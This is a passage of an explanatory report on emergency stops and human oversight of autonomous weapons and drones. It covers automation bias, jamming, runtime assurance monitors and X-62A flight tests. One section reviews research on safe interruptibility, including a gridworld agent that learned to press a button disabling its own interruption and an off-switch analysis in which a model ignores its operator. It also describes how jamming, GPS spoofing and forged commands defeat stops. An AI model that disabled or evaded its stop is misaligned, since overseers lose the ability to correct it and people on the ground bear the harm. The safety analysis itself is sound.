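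Participants changed their minds after receiving advice 23% of the time. This figure combines good and bad advice, so it doesn't measure how often the advice misled them. When the advice came from an algorithm, the rate was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. Telling participants that the algorithm had been extensively tested, rather than that it was still being tested, raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points. Harder pictures raised it by 3.5 points.

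Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. This time they analysed wrong and right advice separately, using only pictures clear enough for participants to check the answer themselves. When the algorithm's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for the cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for the comparison group (15.0–21.3%).

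Military education may explain the difference, but the comparison cannot establish this because the cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and people who choose West Point may differ from their peers before they arrive. The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice. Both groups rejected it in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. Some of those participants may simply have been confident in their first answer. Distrusting a machine can also lead to deaths. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the crew overrode the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

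These experiments suggest that people do not defer to machines as automatically as the Patriot story implies. But participants had to answer every time, whereas someone supervising a drone can fail by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure failures to act. More accurate software may also make over-reliance worse. They cite a review in which people made more over-reliance errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has watched a drone choose correctly 200 times will probably check the next vehicle less carefully.

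### How fast people take over

Researchers have measured how quickly drivers take control when an automated car prompts them to. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers resuming control. A later review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, gives an average take-over time of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases from the literature, with individual averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

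An operator who reacted in 2.72 seconds would just manage to respond within the 3.5 seconds left after a lock at 300 metres. That reaction time would be optimistic for an operator, however, because a driver sits in one vehicle, usually gets a warning and wants to avoid a crash. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the warning was a sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing another visual task, such as reading. An operator watching several video feeds is always doing another visual task, and in the tractor example the operator gets no warning.

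Individual drivers may also have taken much longer than the average for their study, and collisions come from these outliers, as Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. The meta-analysis also did not measure whether drivers did the right thing once they had control. Grabbing a steering wheel takes less judgement than deciding whether a long object on a vehicle is a gun or a sprayer.

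A warning can also come too late. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, two cars signaled their drivers to take over only about half a second before leaving the lane. The cars detected that they had reached their limits, but hardly any driver could have reacted in time.

### Error detectors and false alarms

A drone could similarly warn its operator if a second program checked the recognition network for signs that it might be wrong. One type of detector measures how much the current picture differs from the training pictures, to guard against distribution shift. Another measures how much the outputs of several separately trained networks differ. A third compares the network's result with other evidence, such as a thermal image that shows no hot engine where a tank's should be. Each produces a number, and the operator gets an alarm when that number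 crosses a programmed threshold.

Even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 engagements are wrong. The detector catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, which is about 50. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%.

If only one engagement in 1,000 were wrong, less than 2% of the alarms would be real. As the weapon makes fewer errors, a smaller share of its alarms is real, unless the detector improves too. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the real share in the first example to nearly half. Engineers can do this by raising the detector's alarm threshold, but the detector would then usually miss more real errors.

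How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If the drone automatically breaks off, the detector prevents 9 of the 10 wrong attacks but also stops about 50 good ones. That seems worthwhile for a drone that can circle and try again, but for a Patriot battery facing a real missile, failing to fire one time in 20 could be fatal. If the alarm instead asks the operator to decide, fewer good attacks may be lost, but the operator will soon learn that about 85% of alarms are false. An operator who has dismissed five in a row may also dismiss the alarm about the tractor, particularly with only 3.5 seconds to check.

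The figure of 9 out of 10 also covers only errors that somebody thought to test. A detector trained on the same pictures as the recognition network may treat a tractor with a folded sprayer as ordinary. Several networks trained on one collection may all classify it as a tank, much as the two Patriot batteries agreed in Central Command's account. A detector that uses a different kind of evidence is less likely to share the network's blind spots, although a heat sensor could still confuse a tractor with a tank because both have hot engines.

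### One operator and many drones

Armed forces want one person to supervise many drones. According to CSIS, one first-person-view drone attack currently takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who approves the strike. Autonomy can reduce this number, but each drone then gets less human attention.

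Suppose an operator looks at the video from *n* drones in turn, for 3 seconds each. One drone locks on at 300 metres at a random moment. The chance that the operator looks at its screen at all before impact is

(3 + 7.5) / 3*n*,

provided that this is less than one. With five drones it is 70%, and with ten it is 35%. Some of those glances would come in the last second, when it is too late to act. An alarm could direct the operator to the right screen, but the other nine drones produce false alarms too, and two attacks may start at once.

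Real operators don't look at screens in a fixed order, and they presumably pay more attention to drones near a target. Little published research examines how well people supervise armed drones, and the evidence from other robots is mixed. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) discusses an earlier study of search-and-rescue robots in which human operators helped, for instance by redirecting robots to cover the ground better. It also cites research showing that switching between tasks increases errors and delays. Delays matter more with armed drones, because an abort command that arrives a minute late is useless, while redirecting a search robot a minute late only wastes that minute.

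### Delay, jamming and lost links

Even an operator who reacts immediately is responding to delayed video. If the video takes half a second to arrive and the command takes another half second to return, a drone flying at 40 metres per second will be 40 metres past the position shown on the screen when the command reaches it. With a link through a geostationary satellite, the distance alone adds about a quarter of a second each way.

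Terrain may also cause a link to fail. Drones and their operators often need a nearly straight path between their antennas, and an attacking drone descends towards the ground. If the operator's antenna is 3 metres high and the drone is 20 kilometres away, the curve of the Earth blocks the path once the drone drops below about 10 metres, even over flat ground. Hills and trees block it sooner. The link is therefore most likely to break near the end of an attack, when an abort is most urgent.

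A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a receiver uses. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so if a jammer is 1 kilometre from the drone and the operator's equally powerful transmitter is 20 kilometres away, the noise reaches the drone 400 times more strongly than the command. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency can make up for some of this difference. The operator's receiver is much farther from the jammer, so the drone's video may still reach the operator. The operator could then see the tractor clearly and press abort several times without any command reaching the drone.

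The drone can use a timer to detect that it has lost contact. The control station sends a short signal several times a second, and each one resets the timer. If the timer runs out, the drone starts its lost-link behaviour. It might circle and wait, fly home, land, disarm or destroy itself, or carry on with the attack. If the timer is short, a momentary fade in the signal can make the drone abandon its mission, but a long timer may run out after impact. If the drone locks on at 300 metres and needs 2 seconds to break off, the timer has to run out within 5.5 seconds of the lock.

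No setting is safe everywhere. Flying home requires navigation that works without the link and perhaps without GPS. Landing can let the enemy capture the drone or leave a live warhead in a village. Circling only delays the problem until the battery runs out.

If a drone loses its link during an attack, for example because of jamming, the operator can no longer send an abort. A drone designed to attack unless it receives one will therefore continue, while a drone that needs continuing permission will stop. The second design would save the farmer even if the operator were asleep, provided the operator had to renew permission regularly and a working radio link did not count as permission. But it also lets an enemy protect its tanks with jammers.

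Armed forces want autonomy to solve the problem of lost links. CSIS describes the link to an operator as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, since most of them crash or drift off course when they lose it. Terminal guidance gets around this weakness. But armed forces often add autonomy because the link fails, and an operator can't recall a weapon without a link, so the attacks in which software acts alone will tend to be the ones in which nobody can reach it. Makers can still build in automatic stops that need no link, but those stops cannot use anything the operator notices after contact is lost.

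### Reported deaths in Ukraine

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion article that argues for a treaty, describes two reported cases from Ukraine in which drones killed people without a human choosing the individual target. In one, about two years before the article, ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut in a test and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. He said of the method, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area.

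Castellanos-Jankiewicz does not say whether anyone could have recalled the Bakhmut drones. Kokhanovskyy's remark suggests that the people who launched them relied on choosing an area where they expected to find only enemy soldiers. If a medic or a farmer had walked into the field, recalling the drones might have been the only way to protect them.

More is known about the second case. In July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. According to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, Ukrainian investigators and outside experts examined the wreckage and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer suited to running neural networks. People had programmed the drone to fly to the area, but its software reportedly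 chose the specific target. The drone could operate without remote-piloting components, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that it flew with no link to an operator.

If that is right, nobody could have recalled the drone after launch, however quickly they noticed a problem. The investigators belong to one side in the war, and both articles are opinion pieces that rely on other reporting. Still, investigators can tell fairly well from wreckage whether a drone had a radio, and much better than they can tell why its network chose a target.

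The Zaporizhzhia deaths may not have been caused by a recognition error. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the drone's operators had set it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near civilians sheltering there. This could have happened even if the drone's network recognised propane tanks perfectly. A live operator might have steered away from the building or called off the strike, but might also have gone ahead, since the operators had chosen the station as the target.

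Errors are also harder to find afterwards when a drone has no link. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when drones fly without contact in jammed areas, nobody can verify what they saw or targeted, even after the strike. The force may then record a destroyed tractor as a tank, and engineers would have no picture of the tractor to add to the training data.

### The odds of a successful correction

When a link does exist, one can estimate how often the whole sequence works by multiplying the chances of its steps. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the operator notices a wrong attack 80% of the time. Having noticed, the operator decides in time 90% of the time, the command arrives 70% of the time, and the system obeys 99% of the time. The chance that all of this happens is

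0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.99 ≈ 0.50.

Each step works more often than not, but half of the wrong attacks still go ahead. If 10 of 1,000 engagements start out wrong, about five end with force against the wrong target. Halving the recognition network's error rate would have the same effect as adding this operator. Doing both would leave two or three wrong attacks, assuming the better network did not make the operator less watchful.

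The product also shows which improvements help most. If the chance that the command arrives rose from 0.7 to 0.9, the product would rise to 64%. If the chance of noticing rose from 0.8 to 0.95, it would rise to 59%. A system that always obeyed, instead of 99 times in 100, would add only half a percentage point.

Multiplying averages can mislead, however, because the same conditions often affect several steps. Jamming, for example, may both break up the video and block the command. Suppose the enemy jams half of the attacks. Without jamming, the operator notices 95% of errors and the command arrives 98% of the time. With jamming, these figures drop to 65% and 42%. The averages are still 80% and 70%, but a correction works 83% of the time without jamming and only 24% of the time with it. A test on a range without jamming would measure the 83% rate, even though troops near the front would mostly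 face jamming.

A shorter distance at lock also lowers the odds. An operator who notices 80% of errors with 16 seconds available will notice far fewer with 3.5. The 99% chance that the weapon obeys an abort command assumes that the command bypasses the trained component.

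## Emergency stops that do not depend on the trained component

An abort command bypasses the trained component if it reaches the motors, control surfaces or warhead by a route that the network cannot block. In the drone over the farmland, the abort signal has to go straight to the flight controller, which must always give it priority over the attack rule. An engineer can check this by reading the flight controller's code and tracing the wiring, without understanding the network.

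An emergency stop may still share a battery, an antenna or a GPS receiver with the rest of the drone. If the video and the abort signal use the same antenna, for example, damage that cuts off the operator's view also blocks the abort. Makers can duplicate these parts, but that adds weight and cost, which matter on a small attack drone.

### Six kinds of emergency stop

| Design | What triggers it | What it has to sense | Safe state | How it fails |
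|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator abort | A person's command | The radio signal | Circling, flying home or landing | The person reacts too late, or the signal does not arrive |
| Flight termination | A safety officer's command, or loss of the officer's signal | The radio signal | Engine off, aircraft on the ground | Wreckage hits people, or a false signal destroys a healthy aircraft |
| Time and area limits | The clock or the position reaches a limit | Time and position | No attack in progress, weapon waiting or flying home | The position is wrong, or the mistake happens inside the limits |
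| Self-deactivation | A battery runs down, or the weapon leaves its normal path | Nothing, or its own motion | Weapon unable to explode | It works too late, and the explosive remains |
| Self-destruction | A timer, a missed target or an abandoned mission | Time, height or distance | Weapon destroyed | The blast hurts bystanders, or a dud stays live |
| Runtime assurance | The weapon is about to break a limit on its motion | Position, speed and attitude | Backup controller flying a safe manoeuvre | The sensors, or the assumptions about how the aircraft moves, are wrong |

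An operator abort does the least damage because the drone survives and can continue its mission. Engineers can latch the stop so that the attack rule stays off until a person turns it on again, which prevents a second attack on the next pass.

Flight termination is common on test ranges, where a safety officer must be able to end the flight of a missile or drone that is heading for a town. A separate receiver cuts the engine, forces the aircraft into a dive or sets off a small charge. Ignoring air resistance and any glide, a drone that loses power at 100 metres while flying at 40 metres a second falls for about 4.5 seconds and lands some 180 metres further on. The officer therefore has to consider what lies ahead of the drone as well as what lies beneath it.

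Time and area limits work after launch without a person or a radio link. The Department of Defense directive requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a timeframe and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. If jamming has cut the link, the weapon can only end the engagement. These limits work well against a weapon that leaves its area or operates for too long, but they don't protect the farmer, who drove into the permitted block during the two hours allowed.

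The simplest form of self-deactivation is a battery that runs flat, after which the fuze cannot fire. It needs no sensor, so very little can go wrong. However, the battery may take a long time to run down, and people who find the weapon cannot see whether it can still fire. Other forms respond to the weapon's own motion. In 1944 the US submarine Tang sank after one of its own torpedoes circled back and hit it. Torpedo makers have since used devices that do not have to recognise a submarine and shut a torpedo down if it turns too far back towards its starting point.

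Self-destruction gets rid of the explosive by setting it off. The land-based version of the Phalanx gun fires shells that burst in the air if they miss, because intact shells would fall on the area around the gun. But if a drone diving at a tractor self-destructs 20 metres from the cab, the explosion may injure the farmer whom the stop was supposed to save.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance places a simple, checked monitor between a complex controller and the aircraft. The monitor watches measurements such as position and speed and hands control to a backup before the aircraft breaks a limit. The complex controller can be a neural network or a person. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system supervises human pilots and contains no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out. If the system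 predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

The Boeing 777 airliner uses a similar arrangement. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it has a complex main controller and a simpler second one, which uses the control laws of the older 747 and keeps the aircraft within the limits of that earlier design.

The main calculation is when the backup has to take over. Suppose a quadcopter flies at 30 metres a second towards the edge of its permitted area and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

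*v*² / 2*a* = 30² / (2 × 5) = 90 m.

If it takes half a second to measure the position and hand over control, a drone flying at 30 metres a second covers another 15 metres before it starts to brake. It then needs 90 metres to stop, so the backup must take over at least 105 metres from the boundary. At 15 metres a second, 30 metres would be enough, so a good monitor adjusts the takeover distance to the drone's speed.

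An engineer can check all of this on paper, but the result is only accurate if the numbers in it are. If a heavy payload or a tailwind reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 127.5 metres and crosses the boundary by 22.5 metres. An error in the measured position adds directly to that overshoot, so designers add a margin.

A winged drone cannot brake to a halt in the air, so its backup has to turn. The radius of a level turn is *v*² / (*g* tan *φ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* the angle of bank. At 40 metres a second and a bank of 45 degrees, the radius is about 163 metres. With half a second of delay, the loitering drone has to start turning at least 183 metres from the edge of its block, and earlier if it rolls slowly. A monitor that kept the drone 183 metres from every edge, whatever its direction of flight, would close off about 17%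 of the four-by-four-kilometre block. A monitor that took account of direction would let the drone fly along the edge and would close off much less.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor called Guardrails that hands over gradually. It calculates where the aircraft would go if the backup manoeuvre started now, and finds the smallest margin *h* by which the aircraft would stay within its limits. It then mixes the commands from the two controllers:

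command = (1 − *λ*) × main + *λ* × backup, with *λ* = e^(−*βh*),

where *β* sets how abruptly the backup takes over. If *h* is zero or less, *λ* is 1. Suppose *β* is 0.05 per metre for the quadcopter. At 205 metres from the boundary, the drone could stop with 100 metres to spare, so *λ* is below 0.01 and the main controller is almost fully in charge. At 125 metres, *λ* is 0.37. At 105 metres it reaches 1 and the backup has full control. In outdoor tests, a quadcopter with this kind of monitor stopped from more than 100 kilometres an hour, about 28 metres a second, before it crossed a virtual wall.

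Designers also have to decide whether the network gets control back once the danger has passed. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) says that in the traditional design the backup keeps control for good. It proposes returning control to the network and retraining it during use so that it issues fewer unsafe commands. That may let a robot finish its job, but the network is then no longer frozen, and its behaviour can drift from what testers saw. A very cautious monitor also takes over too often, so *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses trial-and-reward training to decide when to switch. This may save some missions, but it loses much of the advantage of a monitor that people can read.

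### Why a monitor cannot check the choice of target

A monitor compares a measured quantity with a number, which is easy to do for place, time and speed. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, planned a hypothetical flight test of a neural network that flies in formation with a crewed aircraft. Among the quantities that the test aircraft's own monitor might check, they list airspeed, angle of attack, roll rate, airframe load and control surface positions, all of which describe the aircraft itself.

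When the loitering drone dives at the tractor, it is inside its block, within its two hours and below its maximum speed, so a monitor of this kind does not intervene. To stop the attack, the monitor would need a condition such as "the object ahead is not civilian", which nobody can write as a limit on pixels. A second recognition network could check that condition, but the monitor would then depend on a trained component.

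Monitors can still use properties of a target that a sensor measures directly, as the rule for the ship's gun uses speed. A drone's monitor could forbid attacks within 500 metres of any school on a stored map, or on any object shorter than six metres. These rules would prevent many wrong attacks without requiring the monitor to identify the target. If the drone measured length reliably, the length rule would spare most cars and everyone on foot, but perhaps not a tractor with a long sprayer.

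### Trained agents in the X-62A

On the US Air Force's X-62A, a two-seat F-16 converted to imitate other aircraft, either a safety pilot or an automatic monitor can disengage a trained controller. Calspan, which helps run the aircraft, says the experimental software operates alongside the original flight computer and does not replace it. A safety pilot is always aboard, and the monitor can disengage the software if it detects unsafe commands.

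Hobbs and colleagues describe automatic limits that are narrower than those of an ordinary F-16. If the trained agent exceeds one, the system switches it off and gives the safety pilot an F-16 that handles normally and still has room to recover. Their planned test would have added a filter to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft within its airspace, making three layers of protection including the pilot. They assumed daylight, good weather and no enemy interference.

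Trained agents flew the aircraft in 12 tests between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the 412th Test Wing's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. They fought only simulated opponents. Engineers could update an agent with data from one flight and fly the new version within hours. An official attributed this to the safety trips, which makes sense because the trips protected the aircraft from a bad version of the agent, whether old or new. The manager of the dogfighting programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Breaking Defense that the flights had revealed no "major problems" but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

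In mock dogfights in 2023, the agents faced a crewed aircraft, starting with defensive manoeuvres. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In the nose-to-nose engagements, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights.

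This is good evidence that the agents flew acceptably in those fights, but weak evidence about the switch, since nobody needed it. Kohler's statement also leaves out the automatic trips and any of the 21 flights that weren't dogfights. If 1,200 miles an hour was the closing speed, the aircraft would have covered the last 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, too little time for a pilot to reliably notice and correct an error. Safety at that range must have depended largely on rules about how the aircraft approached each other, and on pilots who were ready to step in earlier.

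In September 2024, a human pilot in the X-62A tested the Guardrails stop by trying to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force, the load that a manoeuvre puts on the aircraft and its pilot. The tests covered 14 scenarios over five flights. In one, the pilot tried to fly above 22,700 feet and then below 18,700 feet. In another, the pilot banked hard towards a virtual wall, and Guardrails kept the aircraft flying parallel to it. Singletary and colleagues report that the aircraft stayed within its altitude and airspace limits every time.

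The aircraft exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g. The program kept its commands within the limits, but the aircraft's response overshot them because the real controls are more complicated than the equations assume. The equations treat the aircraft as a single point and ignore wind. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them. A more forceful backup would have reduced this, but the designers wanted to leave the pilot some control. They would have less reason to leave a trained agent that control, so they could make the backup more forceful.

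*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several things that the X-62A still lacked, including real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. The Air Force has since dealt with the first. In tests in April 2026, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft, completing 27 intercepts over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). In a parallel programme, the Air Force tested improved safety rules that prevent an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was also flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a person supervising.

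The X-62A's wiring carries over to a drone at the front, because the drone's flight controller can disengage a trained agent in the same way. The safety pilot's role is harder to carry over. The pilot sits in the aircraft, so an enemy cannot jam the connection between the pilot and the switch. The pilot also watches one aircraft, while a drone operator may be watching ten.

### How a stop can help the enemy or do harm

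An enemy can attack a radio-controlled stop by jamming the command or forging it. Forging it gains the enemy more, because the abort that operators use to spare a tractor could then be used to protect a tank. In their safety analysis, Hobbs and colleagues list 14 common ways for a flight to get into trouble, such as GPS dropout, lost communication and an overloaded pilot. Of these, only a hostile takeover of the aircraft could lead to all six hazards they identified.

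The usual defence is cryptographic. The operator's station uses a secret key to calculate a code for each command, and the drone rejects commands with a wrong code. A counter in the message stops an enemy from reusing a recorded abort. But if a crew loads the wrong key before takeoff, the drone will also reject its own operator's abort, much as the Patriot crew in 2003 lacked one set of the codes that friendly aircraft used. Sharing one key among all drones makes loading easier, but an enemy who extracts it from a captured drone may then be able to stop the whole fleet. The Department of Defense directive accordingly asks for both tamper protection and cybersecurity.

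Limiting what the stop channel can do also helps. If the channel carries only an abort command, an enemy who seizes it can stop the drone but cannot choose a new target for it. A channel that can also redirect the drone is more useful to its operator but more dangerous if an enemy seizes it.

Stops that need no radio command depend on sensors, and an enemy can deceive those too. Suppose false GPS signals make the drone calculate its position 300 metres too far west. The area in which the monitor lets it operate then shifts 300 metres to the east, so the monitor would not stop the drone at a farmhouse 200 metres outside the real eastern boundary. Comparing GPS with a second source, such as the terrain below, makes this deception harder, although on many drones that comparison uses a trained network.

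An emergency stop can itself do harm. If a ship's crew switches off its gun for ten seconds because of a suspicious track, a missile flying at 300 metres a second comes three kilometres closer. Terminating a drone's flight over a village may kill more people than letting it continue to an empty field. The directive allows for this in its definition of failure, which states that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets.

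The best safe state depends on the weapon and the situation. A drone at 1,000 metres can usually circle harmlessly, but for one 50 metres from a tractor, the best option may be a sharp turn into open ground. Engineers can program several responses and have the software choose between them by height and distance, but each one adds software to check.

### Whether training can teach a system to avoid being stopped

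The story of a simulated drone that killed its operator was a thought experiment. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a conference in London in May 2023, and many news outlets reported it as a real simulation. In the story, the drone earned points for destroying air-defence missiles and killed the operator when the operator withheld permission. After further training taught it not to do that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's commands. The Air Force denied having run any such test, and Hamilton said he had misspoken, so the story is not evidence that a trained weapon has ever attacked its operator.

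*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses a simple example to show how a system can learn to avoid being stopped just because stops reduce its reward. A hypothetical warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting a box indoors and 1 point for fetching one from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner still wants the boxes from outside.

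Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on how the system updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate how many points each action will eventually bring. After each step they adjust the estimate towards a new value:

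- Q-learning uses *r* + *γ* × (the value of the best next action).
- Sarsa uses *r* + *γ* × (the value of the next action actually taken).

Here *r* is the reward just received and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a simulated drone reaches a position from which finishing the attack is worth 10 points and breaking off is worth 0, and the operator forces it to break off half the time. Ignoring *γ*, Q-learning values the position at 10, because it counts the best action even when the operator prevents it. Sarsa values it at 5. If another route, outside the operator's radio range, is worth 8, a drone trained with Sarsa will take that route and one trained with Q-learning will not.

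Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. Their proof requires that the system can keep trying every action in every situation, so the stop cannot work every time during training. The chance that it works must start below 100% and rise towards it. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance after *t* steps is 1 − *c* / log *t*. With *c* = 1, the largest value they allow, the system would still ignore about one stop in 14 after a million steps, which is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable in an armed aircraft.

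The result also shows only that interruptions need not teach the system to avoid them, not that the system will accept a stop. A drone may still fly out of radio range because that happens to be the shortest route. The proof covers only a single learner. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers several that learn together, as the drones in a swarm might.

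*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested the idea in a tiny simulated warehouse. The program earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost one point per step. On the way, it had to cross a square where it had a 50% chance of getting stuck until the run ended after 100 steps. It could detour to press a button that disabled this interruption. Pressing the button would score about 40 points, compared with an average of roughly −25 for skipping it.

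After a million training steps, a program trained with a method called A2C had learned to press the button that disabled its stop. A second program, Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored the button, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. It did so only after the researchers made a small change to its code so that it learned from the action the interruption forced on it instead of the one it had proposed. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a system that disables its own stop without any concept of an operator, at least when a button for doing so is within reach and pressing it increases the system's reward.

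A weapon's designers can route the abort signal through a receiver and flight controller that are separate from the trained agent, so that the agent has no command that switches the abort off. The agent may still be able to affect the stop indirectly, for example by flying behind a hill that blocks the signal, so designers also have to consider where it can go.

### The off-switch game

Another proposal is to give the system a reason to accept a stop. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a machine can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The machine is uncertain whether the person wants it to act, so the person's decision gives it useful information.

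Suppose an attack is worth +10 if the target is right, which has a 90% chance, and −20 if it is wrong. Stopping is worth 0. If the machine acts at once, its expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

If it defers to a person who never makes a mistake, the good attacks go ahead and the bad ones do not, which gives 9. Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether the attack is good or bad. The value of deferring is

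0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 20 = 9 − 11*e*.

Deferring is better only if 9 − 11*e* is greater than 7, so *e* has to be below 2/11, or about 0.18.

The higher the probability a machine assigns to its target being right, the less it gains by deferring to the operator. At 99%, acting has an expected value of 9.7 and deferring has an expected value of 9.9 − 10.1*e*, where *e* is the operator's error rate, so deferring is worse if the operator errs more than about 2% of the time. This is a serious problem for a recognition network, because its scores are often not true probabilities. If it wrongly assigns a 99% probability to a tractor being a tank, the machine would calculate that it should ignore the operator when the operator is most needed.

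An inattentive operator can be more useful than a nervous one. In the original example, an operator who never blocks a good attack but misses half of the bad ones raises the value from 7 to 8. A nervous operator who blocks every bad attack but also a quarter of the good ones lowers it from 7 to 6.75. The result depends on the payoffs, however. If a wrong attack counts as −200 instead of −20, acting at once is worth −11, while the value with the nervous operator is still 6.75.

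The game helps explain why a system might accept correction, but it is a poor basis for an emergency stop. In the game, whether the machine obeys depends on its estimate of how reliable people are and on payoffs that someone has to set correctly. Commanders need the stop most when those estimates are wrong. A stop that goes straight to the flight controller does not depend on the machine calculating whether it should obey.

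### What changes when the model is frozen

Orseau and Armstrong note that engineers can finish training a system before adding interruptions. The main difficulty, in their view, is with systems that keep learning while people interrupt them. A frozen model does not learn in flight, so this difficulty does not arise there. A recognition network is even less of a concern, because it was trained to match pictures with labels and was not rewarded for completing an attack.

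Freezing a model preserves whatever it learned earlier. If a simulator stopped a flight agent many times during training and each stop lowered its score, the agent may have learned to stay out of radio range, and it will keep doing so after deployment. It may have learned this without ever observing an operator in the simulator, because some routes earned fewer points than others.

A series of versions can also learn from its operators' interventions, even if each version does not learn during flight. A company may collect data from the field, count every aborted attack as a failure and train the next version on the results. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias of its own, so deleting the aborted flights from the data is not a safe solution either. The remaining flights would contain too few of the situations in which people had to step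 in.

Engineers can test whether an aircraft has learned to fly behind hills, where stop orders may not reach it, by running its old and new versions through the same simulated missions, with the abort link on and off, and comparing the routes. If the new version flies behind hills more often than the old one, but only when the link is on, the stops have probably influenced its training. This check is harder for a language model with fixed weights that receives orders as text, because a stop order becomes part of the model's input and can change its behaviour within a single mission.

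## Stopping and redirecting weapons by spoken or written orders

An operator who can give a drone orders in words can do more than stop it. Suppose a village school stands 600 metres from the tractor when the drone turns to attack. The operator could press abort, which would only break off the attack, or could say, "Hold fire on the vehicles near the school." If the drone follows this order, it breaks off, ignores the school bus that arrives ten minutes later, and keeps looking for tanks in the rest of the block. But several programs, some of them trained components, have to process the sentence before the drone changes course.

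### From speech to a command

In the most cautious design, the language model only turns the operator's words into one of a few fixed commands, and a separate programmed controller operates the drone to carry out that command.

| Stage | What happens to the order | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Software turns the sound into text | Engine noise drowns out "hold" |
| Interpretation | A language model works out what the operator wants | It takes "near" to mean within 500 metres |
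| Translation | The model picks a command such as "exclude area" and fills in the centre and radius | No command fits, or the map does not show the school |
| Execution | The controller carries out the command | It applies the new limit only to attacks that have not started |

If speech recognition misses the first word of "Don't fire on the vehicles near the school," the order is reversed. If the software gets each word right 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all eight words right 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% of the time. If noise lowers the rate per word to 90%, that drops to 43%. Most of these mistakes would be harmless, such as losing a "the", but a stop order should be worded so that losing one word can't turn it into an order to attack. Armies have the same problem with radio. On artillery networks "repeat" is an order to fire again, so a soldier who missed a word asks the sender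 to "say again".

The software can also misinterpret the order when it arrives in full. A soldier would probably look at the field and treat the tractor as covered by the order, but the software needs a specific distance. If the language model sets the limit at 500 metres and the tractor is 600 metres from the school, the drone attacks it. In *Team Players*, an article on plain-language control of naval drones, Strachan warns that language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions and that subtle differences in phrasing could change an order's meaning.

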